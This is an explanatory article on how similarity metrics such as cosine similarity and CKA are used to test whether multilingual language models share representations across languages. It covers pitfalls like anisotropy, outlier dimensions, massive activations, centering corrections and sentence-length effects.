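# Representational similarity metrics as tests of shared cross-lingual representations, and their pitfalls

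## What it means for languages to share a representation space

Multilingual language models are neural networks that learn to predict text in many languages with a single set of parameters. Researchers often claim that such a model represents a sentence and its translation in one common internal space, so that much of the processing does not depend on the input language. The usual evidence is a similarity metric, a number computed from the model's internal vectors for the same sentences in two languages. These metrics are easy to compute but harder to interpret, partly because "sharing a space" can mean several things, and a metric that is informative about one may be uninformative about another.

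### From a sentence to a vector

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary and can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The English sentence "The cat is sleeping on the sofa" might become seven tokens, one per word. Its French translation, "Le chat dort sur le canapé", has six words, but a vocabulary built mostly from English text may well lack "canapé" and split it into two or three tokens.

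The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (a dozen in small models, many dozens in large ones). Each layer recomputes every token's vector, mixing in information from other tokens, or only from earlier tokens in models that generate text from left to right. After a few layers, the vector for "sleeping" can therefore also carry the information that a cat is sleeping. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden states to predict the next token.

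To compare languages, researchers feed the model parallel sentences, which are translations of each other, so that the wording changes but the meaning stays fixed. For instance, *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) takes 1,012 sentences in ten languages from FLORES-200, a widely used translation dataset.

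The cat sentence yields seven hidden states per layer in English and perhaps eight in French, and they don't pair off one to one ("is sleeping" corresponds to the single word "dort"). Most comparisons therefore begin with pooling, which turns a sentence's token vectors into one vector. Mean pooling averages them, while last-token pooling keeps only the final one, here the hidden state at "sofa" or at the last piece of "canapé". The reason to prefer the last token is that in a left-to-right model only its hidden state is computed from the whole sentence; the hidden state at "The" has no information about the words that follow. A compromise is a weighted average that gives later tokens more weight.

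The choice of pooling method changes the results considerably. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared small language models across 36 language pairs on a similarity score from 0 to 1, using the same models and datasets throughout. The average was 0.70 with mean pooling and 0.76 with position-weighted pooling. When they compared each word with its counterpart in the translation instead of comparing sentence vectors, the average fell to 0.36.

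### The semantic hub hypothesis

A model with a single set of parameters could still reserve a separate region of its vector space for each language and do all its French processing in the French region. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that a model's early layers map text from any language into a common space, the middle layers compute in that space, and the final layers turn the result back into words of a particular language. The name comes from neuroscience, where some researchers hold that a central "hub" in the brain integrates information from separate regions for sight, sound and so on.

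The hypothesis says that the middle layers place translations near each other. But near compared with what? Wu and colleagues point out that absolute similarity values are hard to interpret in spaces with so many dimensions, and hidden states have the further awkward habit of pointing in similar directions whatever the text (anisotropy), so that unrelated sentences also look close. They therefore state the hypothesis as a comparison. Let *e* be the English sentence about the cat, *f* its French translation, and *u* an unrelated French sentence, say "Le train part à midi" ("The train leaves at noon"). Write *h*(·) for the vector that represents a sentence at a middle layer, and sim for a similarity function. Then the claim is

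$$\mathrm{sim}\big(h(e),\,h(f)\big) \;>\; \mathrm{sim}\big(h(e),\,h(u)\big)$$

In a shared representation space, an English sentence is more similar to its French translation than to a French sentence about something else. Wu and colleagues tested this with cosine similarity on English and Chinese parallel sentences, and the difference in similarity was largest in the middle layers.

The second part of the hypothesis concerns which language the common space is closest to. In a model trained mainly on English, Wu and colleagues expect the hidden state for the Chinese equivalent of "This paper is so hard to" to lie closer to the output vector of the English word "write" than to that of its Chinese counterpart. Researchers still disagree about this part. According to *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026), some think the middle layers work in English,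 while others think they work with concepts that belong to no language. The first part can also hold without the second, as in BLOOM, a model with a fairly balanced mix of training languages, which satisfied the inequality without any one language dominating its middle layers. The tests of sharing concern the first part.

The layered picture is now fairly standard, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) summarises recent work on multilingual models in much the same terms. There is also a theoretical reason to expect it. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built pairs of artificial languages from grammars that shared abstract upper rules but differed in the lower rules that produce the visible symbols. The best possible procedure for predicting the next symbol works up from the symbols to the abstract structure and then back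 down. If successive layers carry out successive steps of this procedure, the shared structure should be in the middle layers, and the models the team trained on these languages were most similar there.

The unrelated sentence *u* is in French, like the translation, so the inequality doesn't compare the French translation with an unrelated *English* sentence. A model could satisfy the inequality everywhere and still keep English and French far apart, which is not how most people picture a shared space.

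### Shared position, shared pattern, shared use

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, so that each sentence could be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper. Three English sentences lie along the bottom edge: "The cat is sleeping" at 0 cm, "The dog is sleeping" at 10 cm and "The dog is barking" at 21 cm. Where might their French translations be?

**Shared position** means that translations lie close together in the model's own coordinates, with no fitted mapping between the languages. If each French dot sits 1 cm above its English counterpart, the two clouds nearly coincide, so it is reasonable to call their position shared.

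If the French cloud is moved up until it is 50 cm above the English one, the nearest French dot to each English dot is still its translation (50 cm away, against 51 for the next candidate), so the hub inequality holds if we measure similarity by distance. Yet "The cat is sleeping" is now five times closer to the English sentence about the sleeping dog than to its own translation. Roy, Constant and colleagues (2020) introduced the terms *weak alignment* and *strong alignment* in *LAReQA*, a benchmark for finding answers in a pool of many languages. Weak alignment requires only that the nearest item in the other language be the right one. Strong alignment requires that the right item in another language be closer than wrong items in the same language. The semantic hub inequality, as written, is a weak-alignment condition.

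**Shared pattern** means that the sentences in one language are arranged relative to each other as their translations are, wherever the two sets lie. If we rotate the French cloud by a quarter turn and move it so that its dots lie on a vertical line 50 cm to the right of the English cat sentence, at heights 0, 10 and 21, every distance within the French cloud matches the corresponding English one, so the pattern is perfectly preserved. The two languages no longer share position even in the weak sense, because the French cat sentence is now the nearest French dot to all three English sentences.

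Real models can be like this. Zhou and colleagues studied models trained separately, each on only one language, so there was no reason for their coordinates to agree. When they searched for translations by comparing raw vectors across two models, they found the right sentence 0.2% of the time. After they fitted a single rotation on a set of parallel sentences, they found the right match for new sentences 88.7% of the time. The rotation could not change their measure of pattern, because it preserves all distances within a cloud. Separate models are an extreme case, but Doshi and colleagues make the same point about a single model. They constructed a theoretical network that stores the two languages in entirely separate coordinates, and translations still had similar neighbourhoods in its middle layers.

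Two languages can also share position without sharing pattern. If we move the French dots back to the bottom edge, at −4, 10 and 17 cm, every sentence in either language is closer to its translation than to any other dot on the sheet, so even strong alignment holds. But the sleeping dog is nearer to the sleeping cat in English and nearer to the barking dog in French. Closeness between translations limits how much the two patterns can differ, but it doesn't force them to agree.

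**Shared use** means that the model's later computation treats the two languages' vectors as interchangeable. We can't establish this from the dots alone, because it depends on what the layers above do with them. In the first drawing, each French dot is 1 cm above its English partner. If the next layer multiplies the vertical coordinate by a thousand and switches to different weights when the result is large, the model processes French separately even though position and pattern are both shared. Some separate processing has to happen eventually, since the model must continue a French text in French. Roy and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a classifier could identify the language from the hidden states of multilingual BERT, an early multilingual model, with over 96% accuracy at every layer, so the information needed to separate the languages is available to later layers.

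Two languages can also share use without sharing the other two. Suppose the later layers depend only on the horizontal coordinate. The French dots could then sit at any height, say 50, 90 and 52 cm, and the model would still handle each sentence exactly as it handles the translation, even though the French dots are far from the English ones and the distances among them no longer match. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) use this possibility in their survey, *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, to explain why models often carry a task from one language to another even though the two languages' full vectors are not especially close. A classifier on top of the model can give weight to the directions that matter for the task and ignore those that mark the language.

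Two languages can share a representation space without training in one improving the model's performance in the other. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, trained models on sequences of moves from the game Othello, written in several invented languages that used different symbols for the same moves. When two languages had four symbols in common, a small classifier trained to reconstruct the board from hidden states in one language could reconstruct it from the other with 97% accuracy. By that measure, the languages shared a space. But when Hua and colleagues trained the model further in one language, its play in the other did not improve. It improved only when the original training had all languages predict moves in one common set of output symbols, which suggests that the obstacle lay in how the model got from the shared space to its predictions.

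The literature has no settled vocabulary for this. Doshi and colleagues reserve "similarity" for shared pattern and "alignment" for shared coordinates, while Hämmerl and colleagues use "alignment" both for how close translations are and for how well a classifier works across languages. The measure a paper used is therefore a better guide to its findings than the word "aligned".

### Four tests, and the cost of a false positive

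Most of the evidence comes from four tests. *Cosine similarity* measures the angle between a sentence's vector and its translation's, which tests for shared position. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the pairwise similarities among sentences in one language with those among their translations, which tests only for shared pattern. *Translation retrieval* uses vector similarity to look for a sentence's translation in a pool of candidates. It tests for shared position in the strong sense if the pool also contains sentences in the original language, and in the weak sense otherwise. *Cross-lingual probing* trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as topic from hidden states, in one language and applies it in another. It tests for shared position along the directions the probe uses.

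Probing comes closest to testing shared use, but the probe is separate from the model, and none of the four methods shows what the model's later layers do with the vectors. Testing that requires changing hidden states mid-computation and observing the output, as Wu and colleagues also did.

The distinction matters because people use these scores to predict how models will behave, not only to describe them. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, using only English examples, and then finds that English requests and their Swahili translations have very similar hidden states. That similarity doesn't guarantee that the model will also refuse in Swahili. Safety methods already build on this kind of structure. *LASA* (2026), for example, works at the layer where the grouping of hidden states depends most on meaning relative to language. It gives the example of "How can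 I build a bomb?", whose English, Swahili and Bengali versions form one tight cluster.

The developer's inference has two steps, and either can fail. The high score may not reflect shared position if unrelated English and Swahili sentences would have scored nearly as high. Even if translations do share a position, the model may use their representations differently in each language. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained a multilingual model to bring translations closer together and found that better cosine and retrieval scores did not reliably predict better zero-shot transfer, meaning performance in one language after task training only in another. A false positive is likely to do most harm in languages with little test data, because the similarity score may be the only evidence available, and nobody finds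 out it was wrong until the model is in use.

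## Cosine similarity and the high scores of unrelated sentences

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors *u* and *v* with *d* coordinates,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the inner product, the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates. Dividing it by both vectors' lengths gives 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the usual cross-lingual test, researchers pool each sentence into one vector per layer, compute the cosine for each pair of translations, and average over the dataset. *LinguaMap* (2026) uses this procedure to find the layers at which English prompts and their translations diverge, and describes the score as a robust measure of semantic alignment.

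A cosine similarity of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, indicates near-identity only if unrelated sentences score near 0. In most language models, they score far higher.

### How a common mean raises every score

Suppose that every sentence vector at some layer is the sum of a vector *m*, which is the same for all sentences, and a part *s* that is specific to the sentence. Let *m* have a squared length of 9, and let each specific part have length 1 and lie at right angles to *m*. Every sentence vector then has a squared length of 10, and the cosine of two sentences *x* and *y* is

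$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\|m\|^2+s_x\cdot s_y}{\|m\|^2+1}=\frac{9+s_x\cdot s_y}{10}$$

Two unrelated sentences, whose specific parts are at right angles, score 0.90. Two translations whose specific parts have an inner product of 0.5 score 0.95. Even two sentences with opposite specific parts would score 0.80, so scores can only range from 0.80 to 1.

If we subtract *m* from every vector before computing the cosine (centering), the unrelated sentences score 0 and the translations score 0.5. The translations are therefore moderately similar in what is specific to them, and most of their original score of 0.95 came from *m*, which carries no information about any sentence.

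Centering does not change the order of the scores in this example. The semantic hub inequality only requires a translation to score higher than an unrelated sentence, so it holds both before centering (0.95 against 0.90) and after (0.5 against 0). A common mean is therefore a problem mainly for claims about how high a similarity is. In real vectors, the specific parts differ in length and are not all at right angles to the mean, so centering does reorder some pairs.

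### Anisotropy, then and now

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the expected cosine similarity of two randomly chosen words in context. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the value would be 0. In GPT-2, an early left-to-right model, it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh used this value as a baseline for judging how much a word's vector changes with its context. For example, a score of 0.95 for the same word in two contexts suggests that its vector hardly depends on context only if random words score much lower. If two random words score 0.99, the word is less similar to itself across contexts than random words are to each other.

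Current models are at least as anisotropic. Holmström and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of token vectors from a pool of ten languages, and at the layers where cross-lingual sharing peaked, the average cosine was between 0.86 and 0.99. In the example above, an average of 0.86 corresponds to a mean with a squared length of about 6, and 0.99 to one of 99. At 0.99, our pair of translations would score 0.995, so all the evidence of sharing would be a difference of 0.005. One of the models at 0.99 was OPT-6.7B, which was trained predominantly on English and included as a non-multilingual comparison, so a raw cosine near 1 between two languages doesn't require a model that is any good at both.

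These values are for single tokens, and pooling tends to raise them. Averaging a sentence's token vectors preserves their common mean but partly cancels the parts specific to each token. This cancellation grows with the number of tokens, which is why *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) calls anisotropy the precondition for the effect of sentence length. The average similarity of random token pairs therefore can't serve as the reference value for pooled sentences.

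The simplest response is to leave the vectors alone and adjust the score. Ethayarajh subtracts the random-pair average, separately for each layer, which turns the 0.95 of the example into 0.05. The result is hard to compare between models, because a more anisotropic model has less room above its average. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, needed such a comparison for ten models that answered questions in mixed languages, so they also divide by the room that is left:

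$$\tilde{s}=\frac{s-\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Here *s* is the raw cosine and *μ* is the average cosine of random pairs of questions at the same layer. In the example this gives (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5, the same score as after centering. The two scores match exactly because every specific part in the example has the same length and is at right angles to the mean. With real vectors we should expect only rough agreement. The division also magnifies noise. At *μ* = 0.99 it multiplies every difference between raw cosines by 100. Park and colleagues use raw values when they plot one layer against another, because the normalized ones can exaggerate what happens in layers where *μ* is close to 1.

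### Rogue dimensions

The common mean need not be spread over all the coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into its terms, so that coordinate *i* contributes

$$CC_i(u,v)=\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The coordinates' contributions add up to the cosine, and their averages over random pairs add up to the anisotropy, so the calculation shows how much of the anisotropy each coordinate supplies. The paper applied this to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, models from 2018 and 2019 with 768 coordinates per hidden state. If every coordinate contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the anisotropy, but in layers 10 and 11 of XLNet a single coordinate supplied more than 99%. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The paper calls such coordinates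 rogue dimensions.

A coordinate that is always 180 would push every score towards 1, but the other 767 coordinates would still determine the order of the pairs, as with the common mean in the example. A large coordinate that also varies a lot from token to token is a worse problem, because it determines which pairs score higher. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinates and correlated the new cosines with the old ones over the same token pairs. The square of this correlation is the share of variation in the original scores that the remaining coordinates can explain. After one deletion, it was 0.028 for the last layer of XLNet, 0.046 for layer 11 of BERT and 0.819 for the last layer of GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure fell to 0.232 after three deletions. In these layers, one to three coordinates largely determine how cosine similarity ranks the pairs.

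The values of these coordinates depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or the first token of the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. Two sentences always both have a first token and usually both end in a full stop, whether they are translations of each other or unrelated.

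Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the models depend on these coordinates by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. A coordinate's share of the cosine was a poor guide to its importance for the model, although the mismatch was milder in BERT and the dominant coordinates often mattered more than ordinary ones.

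We can't assume the same of newer models. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and identified the coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 of them, out of several thousand. Setting them to zero cut Qwen-14B's next-token accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% and Llama-3-8B's from 49.2% to 41.8%, while zeroing as many random coordinates made almost no difference. Removing the extreme coordinates hardly lowered the accuracy of OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. In most of the models, these coordinates raised the probability of very common words such as "the" and "in".

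The two experiments differ in design, since Macocco and colleagues deleted all the outliers at once and chose them by size, not by their share of the cosine. Still, their result shows that large coordinates are not useless to the model. This matters less for a cross-lingual test, because a coordinate that makes frequent words more likely can help the model and still be irrelevant to whether two sentences mean the same thing.

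### Massive activations in current models

Macocco and colleagues distinguish their outliers, which are large for most inputs, from massive activations, which are larger still but occur only at particular tokens, mostly in the middle layers. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes massive activations as rare, abnormally large values in a few fixed coordinates, often at the first token of the input or at a delimiter such as a full stop or a line break. They matter more here than anything in the last layer because, under the semantic hub hypothesis, the common space should be in the middle layers.

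In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced how massive activations arise. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the second layer produces them when coordinate 894 of its 2,048-coordinate input is large enough. When the team gave the model five random tokens, the output contained massive activations only at the first, the Czech word "stejně". That token had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894 and values below 2 in all its other coordinates. The team also fed the layer random numbers that corresponded to no text. Putting the largest number in coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but putting it in either of two other coordinates did not. They found such a controlling coordinate in all six models they examined, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters and came from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

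The result is an extremely long token vector. Many models begin every input with a special start token, and Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the length of its vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. They also proved that a single direction accounts for at least *M*/(*M* + *R*) of the total squared length of a text's token vectors, where *M* is the squared length of the start token's vector and *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. When they blocked the step that produces the large values in Llama-3-8B, the start token's vector stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, and the token vectors no longer collapsed onto one direction.

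According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the long vector in Qwen3-4B points the same way whatever the input, and keeps its direction and length through the middle layers. Comparing sentences by mean pooling can therefore fail completely. For example, suppose two sentences have ten tokens each, and the first token's vector is identical in both and has length 1,000, while the other nine vectors have length 1. The averages have a cosine above 0.9998 whatever the other tokens are, so even unrelated sentences in different languages would score that high.

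Researchers can fix this by leaving such tokens out of the average. Park and colleagues, for example, pool only the question's tokens and exclude the surrounding instructions and formatting. But excluding special tokens is not always enough. Qwen3-4B has no start token, so if a researcher feeds it a bare sentence, the massive activation can fall on the sentence's first ordinary token.

Descriptions of the same model may also differ because they measure different tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large values at the start token in almost every layer of Llama-3-8B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of 30 to 40 for that model and found no dominant direction in it, though it reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both results for Llama-3-8B could be correct if *Model Internal Sleuthing* left out the start token.

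### The dispute over multilingual encoders

Much of the earlier work on cross-lingual similarity used encoders, which process a whole text in both directions and don't generate text. Two teams disagree about whether multilingual BERT, the best-known encoder, has rogue dimensions.

*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) examined token vectors from the last layer of multilingual BERT in six languages, including English and Sundanese. Random pairs of vectors within each language had average cosines of 0.24 to 0.27, well above zero, but no coordinate contributed more than about 4% of the average. In English-only BERT, one coordinate contributed 38.5%. The paper also looked for outliers, defined as coordinates whose average value is more than three standard deviations from that of the rest, and found no major ones in multilingual BERT.

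Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, did find outliers by the same criterion. They attribute this to using a version of the model that distinguishes capital letters and to averaging the tokens of each sentence first. Averaging reduces the standard deviation, so more coordinates cross the threshold.

Judging by the published numbers, the two teams disagree less than it seems. In the last layer, the only one that Rajaee and Pilehvar report on for this model, none of the outliers that Hämmerl and colleagues list contributes more than 0.03 to an average cosine of 0.61. So both teams find that no single coordinate dominates there. In layer 8, however, two coordinates contribute 0.39 and 0.16 to an average of 0.73. A claim that a model "has no rogue dimensions" therefore needs to specify the layer.

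In layer 8 of XLM-R, a widely used multilingual encoder, Hämmerl and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.92 between random sentences, of which coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77. Removing that coordinate made the correct translation of a sentence much easier to distinguish from the other candidates. They also found that anisotropy can differ between languages. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, the average cosine was 0.49 between random English sentences and 0.69 between random Swahili sentences, so a reference value from English alone would be too low for Swahili.

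### Centering and the other corrections

Corrections to the vectors differ in what they remove, and one of them changes what the comparison tests. To show this, we add a language part to each vector in the example. This part is *a* for English and −*a* for French, where *a* has length 1 and is at right angles to everything else. Each sentence vector is now the sum of the common mean, a language part and a sentence part, and its squared length is 11.

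Global centering subtracts the mean over all languages, which is *m* when there are equal numbers of English and French sentences. Centering per language subtracts the English mean from the English vectors and the French mean from the French vectors.

| Pair | Raw cosine | Global centering | Centering per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sentence and its French translation | 0.77 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
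| English sentence and an unrelated French one | 0.73 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Two unrelated English sentences | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0 |

Global centering makes it clear that the English sentence is closer to an unrelated English sentence than to its own translation. The raw scores have the same order, but the 0.77 in the first row looks fairly high on its own. After centering per language, the translation is the closest of the three.

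Both results are valid, but they measure different things. Global centering moves both languages by the same amount, so their relative position doesn't change and the score still tests for shared position. Per-language centering moves them by different amounts so that their means coincide. This is a very simple fitted mapping between the languages, so a high score afterwards shows only that translations would lie close together if the offset were removed. In the drawing from the previous section, it would realign the French cloud that we moved 50 cm up the page, but not the one that we also rotated. The corrected score therefore tests for something between shared position and shared pattern, and it doesn't show whether the model's later layers are also unaffected by the offset.

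The offset can be large. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) ran words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages through the encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model. He modelled each vector as in our example, as the sum of a grand mean, a part for the concept, a part for the language and a remainder. For words on their own, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variance and the language for 25.7%. He then divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between words for the same concept. This ratio was 1.15 before he subtracted the language part and 2.46 afterwards, compared with 1.01 when he destroyed the correspondence by shuffling. When he placed the words in an English carrier sentence, the language part shrank to 3.8% of the variance, and removing it raised the ratio only from 2.25 to 2.69.

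This is good evidence that an offset can hide a shared arrangement of concepts. It comes from single words in a model trained to translate, so the percentages may differ for sentences in a general language model. Concept and language effects also left nearly 30% of the variance for words on their own unexplained, so centering would not make the languages coincide.

The effect of centering each language separately also depends on which sentences are used to compute the means. With parallel data, both means cover the same content, so their difference is mostly due to language. If the English sentences were about medicine and the French ones about football, subtracting the means would remove differences in topic along with differences in language.

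Centering of any kind leaves each coordinate's variance unchanged, so it fails when rogue dimensions have very high variance. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting cosines matched human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates varied so much that they still determined the scores. Measurements by Holmström and colleagues suggest that some current models have the same problem. At the peak-sharing layers of Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, two directions hold 98% of the variance after centering, so centered cosines would depend almost entirely on those two. XGLM-4.5B needs 1,702 directions to reach 98%, although its random pairs also score 0.90 before centering. The average cosine of random pairs doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is worth also reporting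 how many directions hold 98% of the variance.

*Standardizing* subtracts the mean and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no single coordinate can dominate. It worked best in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, improving results everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. However, it gives coordinates that hardly vary, and may be mostly noise, as much weight as the others. It also can't remove a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates. Standardizing each language separately also centers each language, which changes the claim in the same way.

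*Removing the top principal components* deals with spread-out directions. The method subtracts the mean from a set of vectors and deletes the first few principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most, whether or not they line up with single coordinates. How many to delete is a matter of judgement and can affect the results considerably. With seven deleted, the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human ratings poorly. Deleting just one worked better for RoBERTa, but no number helped much for GPT-2. Mathewson found that the ranking of concepts by cross-lingual similarity hardly changed whether he deleted none or ten.

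The method is riskier in a cross-lingual test than in an English-only one, because the deleted directions may be the ones that separate the languages. Deleting them would then raise the score, much as centering each language separately does. But Holmström and colleagues found models in which language identity lies outside the top components, and in those models the deletion would make the difference between languages more prominent. The researcher should therefore check what the deleted directions contained.

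*Ranking* replaces each value in a vector with its rank among that vector's coordinates, then correlates the ranks of the two vectors. A coordinate with the value 180 therefore counts only as the highest of 768. Unlike standardization, ranking needs no statistics from other sentences. In Timkey and van Schijndel's test, ranks did better than raw cosines in every layer of every model, though often not as well as standardized vectors.

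These comparisons all used English words. They show that the corrections can recover information about meaning, but not which correction best detects sharing between languages. Since the choice of correction can change the same translation pair's score from −0.25 to 0.5, researchers who report only one corrected score should explain why they chose that correction, and ideally choose it before seeing the result.

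### Why a high average cosine need not be harmful

Several researchers have argued that anisotropy, although it distorts the metric, is often not a defect of the model. Holmström and colleagues cite three of these arguments: Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found that anisotropy had limited impact on the clustering of texts, Mickus and colleagues (2024) argued that an even spread of vectors is incompatible with clusters, and Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) found that making a model less isotropic during further training can improve its performance. The argument about clusters seems particularly relevant here, because a model that groups sentences by meaning can't also spread them evenly in all directions.

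In Holmström and colleagues' multilingual study, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the most extreme models on measures of anisotropy and also had the best zero-shot transfer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observe that tasks which use a model's vectors directly, such as judging text similarity, work best at the layers where massive activations compress the vectors most. These are correlations, and a model may perform well despite its geometry. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers should prefer models with low anisotropy, or that correcting the metric fixes a fault in the model.

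Anisotropy can also make real sharing hard to detect. Rajaee and Pilehvar tested this on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with one sentence in English and the other in Arabic, Spanish or Turkish. They clustered the vectors and removed each cluster's dominant directions. The correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.46 for one set of Spanish–English pairs, and from 0.11 to 0.23 for Arabic–English pairs.

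Because they fitted the clusters to each language separately, some of that gain could have come from removing the offset between the languages. They also ran a version that took the clusters, means and directions from English and applied them to the other language. This version scored 0.44 on the Spanish–English pairs and 0.19 on the Arabic–English pairs, keeping most of the improvement. The directions that had obscured the shared meaning were therefore largely shared between the languages as well.

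## Sentence length, word frequency and shared tokens

Centering removes what all sentences have in common, but a sentence can still resemble its translation for reasons other than meaning. A long English sentence usually has a long French translation, everyday words usually translate into everyday words, and names and numbers often stay the same. A metric sensitive to these properties can score translations above randomly chosen pairs even when the model represents no shared meaning across the languages.

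### How averaging makes long texts similar

In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar derive a formula for how mean pooling raises similarity as texts get longer. They model the vector of token *i* as

$$h_i=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_i$$

Here *μ* is the mean vector at that layer, *ε* is a random vector whose *d* coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, and *σ* scales *ε*. The "noise" *σε* stands for everything specific to the token, including its meaning, and has expected squared length *σ*²*d*.

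Averaging *n* independent token vectors leaves *μ* as it is and divides the expected squared length of the noise by *n*. The pooled vector therefore has a squared length of about ‖*μ*‖² + *σ*²*d*/*n*. For two unrelated texts, the two noise parts are almost at right angles when there are thousands of dimensions, so the inner product of the pooled vectors is about ‖*μ*‖². If the texts have *m* and *n* tokens, dividing by the two lengths gives

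$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{\left(\|\mu\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2 d}{m}\right)\left(\|\mu\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}\right)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\rho}{m}\right)\left(1+\frac{\rho}{n}\right)}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

The expected score rises with both *m* and *n*, although the two texts have nothing to do with each other.

Mitra and Kumar illustrate this with random vectors, not model outputs. They use 4,096 dimensions, a mean vector of length 10 and *σ* = 1, so *ρ* is 40.96. For two unrelated texts, the formula gives a score of 0.71 when both have 100 tokens, 0.55 when one has 100 and the other 30, and 0.42 when both have 30.

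The formula assumes that tokens are independent, but in a real model each layer mixes information between them. The hidden states of one sentence therefore resemble each other, and averaging them cancels less noise than the formula predicts. A 30-token sentence may behave like a much shorter one. The formula also fails if a massive activation at the first token dominates the average. Additional tokens then dilute that large vector, and similarity can fall as sentences get longer.

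### How the effect depends on anisotropy

With one token in each text, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + *ρ*), the average cosine of random token pairs. We can therefore work out *ρ* from a published anisotropy value and calculate the expected effect of length. The table shows the results for unrelated texts.

| Average cosine of random token pairs | *ρ* | Two 10-token texts | Two 30-token texts | Difference |
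|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 0.02 (the synthetic setting) | 41 | 0.196 | 0.423 | 0.227 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.345 | 0.612 | 0.267 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.059 |
| 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9990 | 0.9997 | 0.0007 |

Text length has little effect if the vectors have almost no common mean, because unrelated texts then score near 0 at any length, or if the common mean dominates, because they then score near 1. The difference in score between a pair of *n*₁-token texts and a pair of *n*₂-token texts is largest when *ρ* equals √(*n*₁*n*₂). For lengths of 30 and 100 that is about 55, so the synthetic setting, at 41, is close to the worst case. It also doesn't meet Mitra and Kumar's own condition for their model, that *μ* should be much longer than the noise. In their example, *μ* has length 10 and the noise has length 64.

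The last two rows are the most relevant, because they mark the ends of the range that Holmström and colleagues found at peak-sharing layers. For these rows, the formula gives differences of about 0.01 or less, so the synthetic scores of 0.42 and 0.71 are a poor guide to how much length changes a real cosine. Length can still matter, because the difference between a translation and an unrelated sentence can be just as small in such models.

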